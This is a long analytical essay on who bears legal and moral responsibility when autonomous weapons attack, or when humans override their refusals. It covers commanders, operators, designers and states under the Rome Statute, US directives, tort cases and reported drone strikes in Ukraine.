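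A commander who authorises an autonomous weapon for a mission decides before anyone knows what the weapon will find. They are responsible for the risk they chose to take, as Himmelreich argues about the officer in Sparrow's example. Commanders made this kind of decision before autonomous weapons existed. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from DKI APCSS, an American defence studies centre in Hawaii, argues that long-range artillery and bombers had already begun to move those who use force away from those who suffer it. Artificial intelligence speeds up this trend, the chapter argues, but does not fundamentally change the moral structure.

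A commander who supplies the second key approves one attack on one target. They may not have wanted the attack, but it cannot happen without them. The second key exists to make another person think about the attack. A commander who types the code without looking has not done the one thing required of them, and the operator's earlier check is a poor excuse.

Finally, a commander may fail to supervise the operators. This commander may not have known about the attack. If they are to blame, it is for not using their authority over the operators, which nobody else had.

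Being responsible for a decision does not always mean deserving blame for it. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Ranger platoon through a long firefight in the Afghan mountains in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong place, wounding two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told a superior that it was "my decision and my responsibility".

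This would have been true even if Ramos had said nothing, because the platoon leader had the authority to decide. It is much less clear that Ramos deserved blame, since every source agreed. Ramos now thinks that a system that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome, though the decision should stay with a human. When a governor blocks a weapon from firing, it raises a flag of this kind. So a commander who approves an override can't say, as Ramos could, that all the evidence pointed the same way.

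### Who commits the crime

The Rome Statute created the International Criminal Court (ICC), which can try only human beings. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the treaty, and their soldiers would normally answer to their own courts, but lawyers still use the treaty as a common reference. Its list of war crimes includes intentionally directing attacks against civilians, or against schools that are not military objectives, and intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will do clearly excessive harm to civilians.

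Article 25 sets out the main ways in which a person can be responsible for such a crime.

- They commit it, alone, jointly with others, or through another person.
- They order or induce it, and somebody carries it out or attempts to.
- They help somebody commit it, for instance by providing the means, and do so for the purpose of making the crime easier.

Someone who orders an override to kill the children has clearly ordered a crime. Turning the second key is harder to classify. If we treat it as help, the superior can reply that their purpose was to destroy a building, not to make a crime easier. A prosecutor would probably do better to argue that the operator and the superior committed the crime together. The ICC's judges have taken this to require a common plan and an essential contribution from each person. Turning the second key is an essential contribution because the override can't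 happen without it.

An officer who only authorised the weapon for the mission provided the means for a crime, but hardly ever with the purpose of enabling one. An officer who failed to supervise falls under Article 28 on command responsibility, not Article 25.

| What the commander does | Most relevant rule | Main difficulty for a prosecutor |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the override | Article 25, ordering | Proving what the commander knew about the target |
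| Authorises the weapon for a mission | Article 25, assisting | The commander usually knows only that a mistake is possible |
| Supplies the second key | Article 25, committing jointly | Proving that the commander read the warning |
| Fails to supervise | Article 28 | Proving that a subordinate committed a crime |

Under Article 33, an operator's plea of superior orders succeeds only if the operator had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The plea is harder to make after the weapon has refused to attack. An operator who has just read that the building is a school in use can hardly claim not to have known, and an order to bomb it anyway is manifestly unlawful. But if the screen showed only "protected building", and most such refusals had proved mistaken, the operator might have a defence. Even if it succeeds, that defence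 does not protect the person who gave the order.

### The problem of recklessness

Under Article 30, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless another rule sets a different standard. People intend a result if they mean to bring it about, or if they are aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. According to Spadaro's *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023), the ICC's appeal judges have read the second condition as requiring virtual certainty about future events.

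This standard is very hard to meet in override cases. In the careful army imagined earlier, 27 per cent of refusals are sound, so an operator who overrides one without looking knows that there is more than one chance in four that the attack is unlawful. That is reckless, and most people would think it very wrong, but it is far from virtual certainty. Even in the careless army, where 82 per cent of refusals are sound, the operator could say that they hoped this refusal was one of the unsound ones.

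The standard may treat the commander more severely. Suppose a commander tells operators to override every refusal without reading it, and they do so twenty times. If the refusals are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of these attacks is unlawful is

$$1 - 0.73^{20} \approx 0.998$$

The commander can be virtually certain that the policy will lead to an unlawful attack, even though no operator can be certain that a particular attack is unlawful. A court would still have to decide whether certainty that some attack will be unlawful amounts to intent to attack the civilians who died. I would not count on a conviction, but the commander's knowledge is a better basis for one than the operator's.

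The legal scholar Marta Bo examined weapons with some autonomy in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021). *Mens rea*, or "guilty mind", is the mental element of a crime. Some legal systems recognise a weaker form of intent, *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible result and accepts it. According to *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary from the Asser Institute, where Bo works, even this standard would be too high to meet in most cases where humans and machines choose targets together. Autonomy changes what the humans perceive, so they may never become aware of the particular risk.

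An override to fire can be one of the exceptions. If the screen shows that the target may be a school, the operator and the holder of the second key know of a particular risk to particular people. Their acknowledgement of the warning would be strong evidence against them under *dolus eventualis*, though it might not be enough under the ICC's stricter standard. In such cases the record of acceptance is legally useful, but only where the law punishes people for knowingly running a risk.

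Kevin Jon Heller, another legal scholar, thinks that critics exaggerate the accountability gap, and compares the mistakes of autonomous weapons with those of humans. The comparison is partly convincing, since a soldier who honestly mistakes a school for a barracks commits no war crime either. Bo's reply, *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), describes the gap as a problem of people having little or no control over the weapon. An operator who overrides a refusal has control over the attack, so this case mostly raises the older problem of mistaken and reckless soldiers.

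Bo has also asked about people who fail to stop a weapon. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that targets a bus full of civilians, and an operator who does not suspend the attack. It may matter whether the operator missed the danger or saw it and let the attack proceed. It is also uncertain how far the law of war crimes punishes such omissions. An override to fire does not raise the question of omissions, because somebody has given a command.

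### Command responsibility

Article 28 makes military commanders responsible for crimes that they neither ordered nor wanted. It has three main elements.

1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly.
2. The commander knew that they were committing it or about to, or should have known in the circumstances.
3. The commander did not take all the necessary and reasonable measures in their power to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it to the authorities.

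Command responsibility is appealing because its "should have known" standard lets a court convict a commander who was careless, even though the subordinate must have acted with intent.

The case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita shows the danger of taking this too far. Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945, when they massacred civilians in Manila and elsewhere. As Oimann and Salatino (2025) recount in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, an American military commission sentenced him to death although nobody had shown that he ordered the killings or knew about them. He maintained that the breakdown of communications had left him unable to control his troops. Two members of the US Supreme Court strongly dissented. Modern courts put more weight on effective control, which the judges who tried the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba defined as the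 "material ability" to prevent or repress crimes or to refer them to the authorities. (Appeal judges later overturned Bemba's conviction, partly over which measures had been reasonable.)

### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

If an autonomous weapon counted as a subordinate, command responsibility would cover what it does on its own. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, think it can count as one, because commanders can direct a weapon, replace it, withdraw it or confine it to an area, much as they can with soldiers. A subordinate who has an excuse, such as insanity, may escape punishment while the commander remains responsible for not preventing the act. Buchan and Tsagourias therefore conclude that a commander can be responsible for a weapon's forbidden act even if the weapon is not guilty of anything.

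Spadaro disagrees, for roughly these reasons.

1. Command responsibility requires effective control over a subordinate, which includes the ability to prevent crimes, to punish them and to refer them to the authorities.
2. Nobody can punish a weapon or send it for trial.
3. The subordinate must also have committed a crime in all its elements, including the mental one.
4. A weapon has no guilty mind.
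5. A commander therefore cannot be responsible under this doctrine for what a weapon does by itself.

Spadaro adds that commanders withdraw and redirect every kind of weapon, including howitzers, which nobody considers subordinates. Excuses also apply only to beings that could normally be guilty, which a machine never could be.

The point about punishment seems weaker than the point about the crime. A commander cannot punish a soldier who died in the attack, but may still be responsible for failing to prevent it. If the law did not require a crime, however, a commander could become a war criminal because a weapon malfunctioned, and Spadaro objects that this would punish people without guilt. The general who carefully sent out the weapon that destroyed the farm workers' bus would be in much the same position as Yamashita.

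An autonomous weapon can also be compared to a military dog, which chooses its own path and sometimes bites the wrong person. When that happens, we ask whether the handler released it in a sensible place and tried to call it off, and whether the army had trained it properly, rather than putting the dog on trial. The law doesn't need to treat the dog as a subordinate, because the handler answers for their own decisions. The comparison therefore supports Spadaro and suggests that we should look first at what the humans did.

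The comparison with a dog handler also has limits. A handler has usually worked with one dog for months and knows its moods, whereas an operator may have to work with a new version of the governor after every software update. Unlike a dog's mistake, an error in one map can be repeated by a thousand drones. The handler is also usually close enough to see what the dog is doing, and a dog bite rarely does as much harm as a bomb.

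A guide dog is a better comparison for overrides than a military dog. Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey a command to cross when a car is coming. An owner who drags the dog into the road anyway is to blame for what happens, unless the dog has repeatedly stopped for no good reason. But a guide dog can see the car, while the governor may have only a map to locate the school.

### How an override brings the doctrine back

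Under Spadaro's argument, command responsibility still covers crimes by a weapon's human operators. Spadaro does not discuss operators who override a weapon's refusal, but they are ordinary human subordinates, so the argument easily extends to them.

If the operator sees the children in the yard but still signs, obtains the second key and fires, the operator has committed a war crime, and the officers above can be responsible for failing to prevent or punish it. In Arkin's design, the system notifies higher authorities when the second key goes in. An officer who reads the notice in time should stop the attack. One who reads it an hour later should secure the log, suspend the people involved and refer the case to investigators. An officer who never reads such notices may still be responsible if another school is hit the following week, because they should have known.

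Commanders also have duties before anything goes wrong. Spadaro lists training operators to understand the system and its faults, setting limits on where and when they use it, and obtaining reports on attacks. A first malfunction may involve no crime, because nobody had the necessary knowledge. But it puts the commander on notice, and if the fault is serious enough, the commander may have to stop using the system until engineers correct it. For a weapon that can refuse, reasonable measures would also include reading the override log, investigating a sample of refusals, and disabling the override for operators who misuse it.

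Arkin and colleagues would ideally give the second key to the operator's immediate superior, who is also one of the people with a duty to investigate the operator's crimes. If the superior approved the attack, an honest report would incriminate them both. It would be better to give the second key to an officer outside the operator's chain of command, or at least to send the log straight to somebody who had no part in the decision.

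Command responsibility under Article 28 applies here only if the operator has committed a crime. An operator who wrongly believed, on good evidence, that the pupils had left has not committed one. Under the ICC's strict standard, neither has an operator who clicked through the warning without taking it in. In both cases, a court could not convict the commander under Article 28, even if the commander had known for a year that the map was out of date. A commander who keeps operators badly informed may therefore make it harder to convict anyone, including the commander.

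### Proposals for filling what remains

Jain (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, surveys legal doctrines that might make an individual responsible for harm caused by an autonomous weapon. A court could treat the weapon as the innocent instrument of the person who uses it, accept recklessness or negligence in place of intent, or adapt command responsibility to cover some of what machines do.

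Paola Gaeta also supports the idea of the weapon as an instrument. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), she would extend the rule about committing a crime through another person so that weapons count as "unwitting intermediaries". It is unclear how much this adds. A commander who deliberately sends a weapon to kill civilians has committed the crime just as they would with a rifle, while one who did not mean it to kill civilians still lacks the intent, even if the weapon counts as an intermediary.

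Lowering the mental element would do more, because it would cover the operator who overrides without looking, and once the operator is guilty, the careless commander may be too. Some law already includes recklessness. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires certain grave breaches to be "wilful", and the ICRC's commentary counts recklessness as wilful. Critics worry that convicting people of war crimes for negligence would weaken the courts' moral authority, but recklessly ignoring a warning about a school is worse than ordinary carelessness, and a separate, lesser offence could reflect the difference.

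Other proposals do not require anyone to have committed a crime. Kraska, cited by Spadaro, prefers a broader idea of command accountability that includes administrative and other non-judicial measures, and Dickinson argues that scholars have overlooked administrative accountability. An army can remove or refuse to promote a commander whose operators override everything, without proving that anyone committed a war crime. This seems the most promising response to reckless overrides, but it depends on the army being willing to discipline its own officers. Some proposals would hold the state responsible, and SIPRI (2022), a Swedish peace research institute, treats state responsibility as one of the two main legal frameworks, alongside the criminal responsibility of individuals.

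### Whether command responsibility works in practice

Oimann and Salatino accept that command responsibility makes sense in theory for AI-controlled weapons, but ask whether it fits how people actually assign and feel responsibility.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. In an experiment by Kneer and Christen, people in Japan, Germany and the United States judged Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers. The Japanese participants considered a commander who sent an autonomous weapon as responsible as one who sent a human pilot. The Germans and Americans considered the commander who sent the autonomous weapon more responsible. In a study by Caspar and colleagues, volunteers who gave orders rated their own responsibility higher when a robot carried them out than when a person did.

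Kneer and Christen's participants held the commander who sent the autonomous weapon less responsible than the human pilot who did the same thing. Obedience experiments like the one with officer cadets suggest that both the person who gives an order and the person who carries it out have a weaker sense of agency than someone who acts on their own.

Oimann and Salatino infer that when the subordinate is a machine, part of the responsibility falls on nobody. A commander can be responsible for deploying the weapon, but not fully for what it then does. They note that Hindriks and Veluwenkamp reject this reasoning because it assumes that a machine's act must warrant as much blame as the same act by a human. The objection seems right. If a lorry's brakes fail through nobody's fault, nobody has to take the blame that a malicious driver would have deserved.

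An override adds the person missing from these cases, because the operator who fires is in much the same position as the pilot. People might therefore blame the operator about as much as a pilot, and the commander less, but none of these experiments included a weapon that had first refused to fire.

Oimann and Salatino worry that if blame is easier to shift onto machines than onto people, superiors may delegate to machines for that reason. When there is an override, superiors are more likely to be tempted to blame the operator, who has signed a form and is usually more junior. Oimann and Salatino do not conclude that commanders who feel less responsible are less responsible. We hold commanders responsible partly to make them supervise, and this reason applies however responsible they feel.

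### What current policies require

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and obey the law of war, any relevant treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the revision for keeping the phrase about human judgment without clarifying it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

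In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the drones hunt for them one by one. If these attacks violate the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. The question would be easier if the drones could not continue without new approval, because somebody would have to decide whether to attack the scattered tanks.

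The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires a weapon that cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended to end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. An operator who tells it to continue is doing something close to overriding a refusal to fire. But this rule concerns the limits of the mission, not the legality of the target. The directive does not set out who may override a refusal made on legal grounds, whether a second person must agree, or what the operator must read first. The duty to follow the law of war would forbid overriding a sound refusal to attack a school, as it forbids the attack itself.

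These rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version seems to have become public by early December. The targeting doctrine revised in April acknowledges, as Bloomberg News reported, that military AI needs "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them.

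Congress has considered more detailed rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. Weapons would have to let humans supervise them and intervene or end an attack, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and record the data and logic behind the choice of targets. A central database would log failures and near misses. Liang was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the draft, and the House version left more to the Pentagon.

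The power to end an attack is an override to stop. The summary of the draft does not make clear whether manual control includes an override to fire. The records would help an inquiry into either kind of override, especially if they also covered attacks the weapon refused to make. Without records of these refusals, the inquiry could not work out how often they were mistaken, or whether a commander should have noticed that operators were overriding correct ones.

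The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean supervising the weapon in real time or only setting limits on its operation beforehand. Like the American phrase, the wording leaves commanders to work out how much involvement is enough. The policy also treats human involvement as the safeguard, but when an operator overrides the drone's refusal and bombs the school, a human is setting a safeguard aside.

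Allies who fight together may have to work under more than one such policy. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, stresses that Australian commanders answer to Australian law whatever targeting standard a coalition partner uses, and must exercise command responsibility for recommendations from systems they did not build. An Australian commander who held the second key to an American drone would need to know which country's rules the drone had applied when it refused.

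## The responsibility of designers, manufacturers and states

An Australian officer who holds the second key to an American drone relies on programmers and lawyers in another country who decided long beforehand what the drone would refuse to attack. If the drone does not refuse an attack, or refuses for a reason nobody can understand, those programmers and lawyers may have contributed more to any deaths that follow than anyone at the console.

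### Four faults behind a destroyed school

If the drone destroyed a school with children inside, an inquiry could find any of at least four different faults by the people who built the governor. Designers have different obligations in each case.

If the governor has no rule about schools, it permits an attack on one without a warning, and the operator has nothing to override. Designers cannot think of everything the law protects, but they have a duty to search for it systematically with lawyers and to list plainly what the rules leave out. A commander who sees from the list that schools are missing can keep the drone away from towns.

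The governor may also have a rule that misstates the law. For example, the rule might protect only a school's main building, allowing a bomb to hit the classrooms across the playground. Designers are responsible for translating the law accurately, and they can hardly do so without testing the rule on cases devised by people who did not write it. A rule can also be too cautious. If it forbade attacks within two kilometres of any school, it would block so many lawful attacks that operators would stop reading the refusals, and the designers would share the blame when an operator overrode a correct one.

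Even when the weapon's rule is right, its evidence may be wrong because the camera misses children in poor light or the map was made before the school was built. Designers have a duty to give the army honest measurements of how often such errors happen in the conditions where the weapon will fly. If the army supplies the map, the army is responsible for keeping it current.

Finally, the interface may be at fault even when the rest of the system works. The governor identifies the school and blocks the attack, but the operator sees only "protected building", takes this to mean the disused chapel next door, and overrides. The designers failed to make the interface show information that would have saved the children. This fault bears most directly on overrides, because the interface limits what the operator can know. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS wanted states to provide "understandable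 human-machine interfaces" to promote responsibility.

Buyers shape the interface too. A SIPRI note on the expert group's meeting page, published by UNODA (2026), points out that buyers specify during procurement how people and machines will interact. If a company offers a display that shows operators the evidence behind each refusal, and the ministry buys a cheaper one that doesn't, the ministry has chosen to leave operators without that evidence.

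### Signing for a constraint

Arkin and colleagues want the people who write the rules, and those who translate them for the machine, to accept responsibility for each constraint. In one respect this acceptance is stronger than the operator's, because a programmer who certifies that a rule matches the law vouches for it to every commander and operator who will use the weapon. Certifying a rule without checking it is therefore wrong in itself, as it is when a doctor certifies a pilot as fit to fly without an examination.

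The programmer is also better placed to sign honestly, because they have months instead of seconds, can ask a lawyer, and are not under fire. A programmer who doubts the rule can decline to sign without risking anyone's life, though they may lose their job.

In another respect the programmer's acceptance is weaker. The operator signs for an attack on a building they can see, so their signature is evidence that they knew about particular victims. The programmer's signature cannot be such evidence, because they are signing for a rule that will apply to thousands of buildings they will never see.

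When people sign for each constraint separately, nobody signs for the worst fault, which is a missing constraint. An army could also ask one named person to certify that the whole list covers everything the law protects in the region where the weapon will operate. An honest lawyer would attach exceptions to such a certificate, and commanders would find the exceptions useful.

A rule that was accurate when somebody signed for it can become misleading, for instance when a school opens or a treaty changes. So a specific promise would be better here too, such as a commitment by the programmer's employer to review each constraint every six months and after every wrongful attack.

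### Why the law rarely reaches designers

Most of these faults result from carelessness, and the law has trouble holding careless designers responsible. In 2014, Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack examined whether the developers of autonomous weapons could be liable for war crimes. One obstacle is that a war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict, but a programmer may finish the work in peacetime, years before anyone fires the weapon.

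The gap in time between programming and attack may not be decisive, because help given before a crime can still count as assisting it. But somebody must commit the crime. When a rule is badly written, often nobody does, because the operator believes that the target is lawful, and so the programmer has not assisted a crime.

The gap between design and use is also shrinking. Gerald Mako notes in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that a weapon can now receive a software update or a new sensor within a week that greatly expands its abilities. An engineer who rewrites a targeting rule during a war, for use in that war, is working in the context of an armed conflict.

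The intent requirement is harder to overcome. Under the Rome Statute's strict mental element, a programmer who forgets to include a rule against attacking schools commits no war crime. Leaving the rule out so that the army can bomb schools might be one, but a prosecutor would have to disprove the innocent explanation that the rule made the weapon refuse too many lawful targets.

Victims might instead sue the manufacturer for damages, as people do when a car has defective brakes. In the United States, the manufacturer could raise the government contractor defence. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned in 1983 after his helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. The escape hatch opened outwards, and his father argued that water pressure had held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law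 for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

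If a ministry approved a governor that protects only the schools marked on a certain map, a company that built it as approved could probably use the defence. A company that mistranslated an approved rule might not, because its product did not conform to what the ministry approved. The third condition gives companies a good reason to report dangers they know about, but little reason to look for others.

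Foreign victims of combat face another barrier. Families of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Vincennes's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims. It held that in wartime the military owes no duty of reasonable care to people against whom it directs force, and that allowing suits against its suppliers would indirectly create such a duty.

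Both rulings can be defended, because judges are badly placed to second-guess how a navy designs its ships and contractors would add the cost of lawsuits to their prices. But together they mean that an American company may have to answer for a bad rule only to the ministry that bought the weapon, and that ministry may have asked for the rule.

### The override that nobody signs

Everything so far assumes that the people who build the weapon want its refusals to work, but a maker or buyer can remove a refusal before the weapon reaches the front.

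In the invented example of the careful army, the governor blocked 67 of every 1,000 proposed attacks. An old map of schools caused 45 of these blocks, only three of which were justified. The operators complain, a ministry official asks the manufacturer to drop the school rule from the next version, and the company agrees.

The change prevents 42 false refusals per 1,000 proposals, but it also removes three correct ones, so the governor lets through five unlawful attacks instead of two. If the army proposes 10,000 attacks in a year, the ministry should expect about 30 more unlawful attacks to get through. Operators who checked the evidence would have caught most of these, but they no longer see a refusal to check.

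An official who removes a rule from the weapon's software overrides every refusal that the rule would have produced, and may do so just by approving a new version. Arkin's design requires a warning, a second key and notice to lawyers for a single override, but the official's decision involves none of these. No operator will sign for the attacks that follow, because the weapon will no longer refuse them.

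Those operators may even feel safer if they trained on the earlier version, because they will take the absence of a warning as a sign that the governor has checked for schools. An operator who sees children in the yard and fires is still to blame. But an operator who sees only a roof, and reasonably relies on a check that no longer exists, has a good excuse, and whoever removed the check without telling them is to blame instead.

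Responsibility for harm from these weapons can be compared to responsibility for a factory accident. If the owner orders a press without its safety guard because the guard slows production, and a worker loses a finger, people would blame the owner's decision rather than what the worker did that morning. That decision came first and endangered everyone who used the machine. The manufacturer also bears some responsibility, because it supplied the press without a guard knowing why the owner wanted it that way.

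Removing a rule is not always wrong. A rule that blocks every attack within sight of a museum probably forbids more than the law does, and narrowing it corrects a mistake. The ministry in the example could replace the map with recent photographs, which would reduce both unlawful attacks and false refusals. The official is at fault for accepting 30 more unlawful attacks when there was a better way to stop the false refusals.

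An official who removes a legal constraint from a weapon, like the commander who tells operators to override every refusal, can be nearly certain that some unlawful attacks will follow. It would be sensible to treat the removal as an override, with two named people, written reasons and a notice to lawyers. The record would be more useful here than at a console, where a log already identifies the operator, because it can easily become unclear who made a decision that took several meetings and a purchase order.

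If the army removes the rule after delivery, the manufacturer's share of responsibility depends on what it could foresee. A company that sells a governor whose legal rules any customer can switch off has chosen to treat those rules as optional.

A dispute in early 2026 raised the related question of who may set the limits. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused the Pentagon's demand to allow every lawful use of them. It wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a February statement that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

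The quarrel was about terms of use rather than a rule inside a weapon. The Pentagon reasonably argued that voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's policies, and that an army cannot easily plan around a supplier's veto. Anthropic argued that the maker of a system may know better than the buyer where it fails. Whoever was right about the contract, a ministry that insists on dropping a limit after the maker has warned of a failure can no longer claim ignorance of the risk. Under the *Boyle* rule, the warning would help protect the company from a lawsuit but would not help the victims.

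### Two attacks said to be autonomous

Two events reported in 2026 show what happens when nobody can override a weapon at all.

The earlier one took place in 2024 near Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine but became public only on 10 June 2026. Ten Ukrainian drones reportedly cut their communications, searched an area with onboard AI and attacked what they found. At least two Russian soldiers died, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company and told New Scientist, "There is no connection to the drone at all ..." (AvBrief, *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*).

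This is good evidence of autonomy if he is right, but it rests on his word. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially says it does not field such weapons. A manufacturer may also gain from a reputation for advanced drones. Mako adds that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators could not easily establish whether the soldiers were fighting, wounded or trying to surrender.

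The evidence is better for the second attack. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian officials and forensic experts gave these reasons for thinking that the drone was autonomous.

- Drones of this type that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
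- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. The one in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no encryption, so experts could see stored images of the terrain.
- The code showed which kinds of target its makers had trained it to recognise.

The missing antenna and the radio silence make it very unlikely that anyone steered the drone or could have called it back. But an old-fashioned cruise missile may have no link to an operator either. The code matters more, because it suggests that the drone could select its own targets. All the investigators were Ukrainian, and the wreckage they showed reporters came from two drones other than the one that killed the three civilians.

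According to The Insider, operators directed the drone to a particular petrol station, where it was supposed to select a target on its own, probably a propane tank. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it arrived. On this account, the three people died because of a navigation error on the way to a place that humans had chosen, not because the drone selected them as targets.

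### Who can answer when there is no link

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Perhaps nobody did, but the people who sent the drone knew that it carried an explosive, that its target was a petrol station in a city, and that civilians buy petrol there. If the station was not a military objective, or the expected harm to civilians was excessive, the attack was already wrong when they launched the drone. They can answer for that decision, and the drone's autonomy does not excuse them. The ICC could in principle try them, because Ukraine accepts its jurisdiction over crimes on its territory.

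The question for the designers is what the drone should do when it cannot reach its target. A drone that turned back towards open ground or disarmed its warhead might have spared all three. The expert group's December draft asked states to ensure that people can deactivate these weapons in time, or that the weapons can destroy or neutralise themselves. Only a built-in mechanism would help with a drone that has no antenna.

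A drone without a communications link cannot receive an override to stop or an override to fire. A commander who learns that a school bus has pulled in at the petrol station cannot stop the attack. If the drone had a governor that refused to fire because it detected people beside the tank, nobody could overrule it. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wise to leave out the override to fire, and a drone beyond radio range lacks it whether or not its owners want that.

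The main loss is therefore that nobody can correct the weapon when it wrongly permits an attack. Responsibility moves back to decisions made before launch about the area, the time, the target types and what the weapon does in uncertain cases. The people who made these decisions can explain them, but they may be unable to explain what happened after launch, especially near Bakhmut, where nobody had a video feed.

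If nobody can say whom a weapon killed or why because it had no recorder, that should count against whoever sent it out, since they knew beforehand that there would be no record. A lorry driver who disconnects the device that records driving hours cannot complain if an inspector assumes he drove too long. Recording is not always possible in a weapon that destroys itself, though the unencrypted computer in Zaporizhzhia shows that some evidence can survive by accident.

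Component makers are further removed from the harm. The Nvidia computer cost a few hundred dollars, and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the company does not sell it in Russia but that resellers do. A maker of general-purpose computers has little control over their final use. Its responsibility grows if it keeps selling to a reseller after learning that the reseller supplies drone factories.

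### The state

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under the articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that international law attributes to it and that breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributed to it, even when soldiers exceed their orders. The responsible state must stop the breach and make full reparation.

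State responsibility deals with several of the earlier problems. An inquiry need not decide whether the operator, the commander or the official who removed the rule is most to blame, since all of them may have acted for the state. The state also cannot shift the blame to the drone. Stop Killer Robots told the expert group in March that responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. This may be true of individual blame, but a state can be made to pay for damage done by a weapon that nobody controlled.

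State responsibility has two weaknesses. First, it still requires a breach of international law, and the laws of war often require reasonable precautions rather than perfect results. If a careful army sends out a well-tested weapon and it destroys a bus full of farm workers for no reason that anyone can find, there may be no breach. Second, victims can rarely enforce it. They usually cannot sue a foreign state over the acts of its forces in war, so they depend on their own government to bring the claim.

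Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989 on behalf of the families of those killed on Flight 655. The two governments settled in 1996, eight years after the deaths. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal responsibility, and no court ruled on who was at fault.

In 2016, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" as a remedy for the first weakness. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation.

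1. An autonomous weapon can do what would be a serious violation of the laws of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly.
2. Criminal law should not convict people who lack a guilty mind.
3. Domestic law met a similar problem when industrial machines injured people, and it answered by developing the law of torts alongside the criminal law.
4. International law should likewise hold states liable for the serious violations that their autonomous weapons commit, whether or not a person is guilty.

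The state is a sensible party to hold liable, because it decides which weapons to buy and can spread the cost among its taxpayers. In a later article (2022), Crootof extended her proposal for state liability to all weapons and to lawful as well as unlawful attacks. A family whose house an army destroys needs a new one even if the army made a lawful mistake.

War torts would require the state to pay compensation whether or not the operator had signed. They would also give the ministry that removed the school rule a reason to count the 30 unlawful attacks. The strongest objection is that a rich state may treat the payments as a price for killing. Domestic tort law has the same defect, and we keep criminal law alongside it for people who injure others deliberately. Another objection is that families would not learn from compensation who decided to take the risk, so a fund would have to publish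 its findings as well. States would also have to agree to pay, and those with the most weapons have the least reason to agree.

### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to decide, when they study, develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

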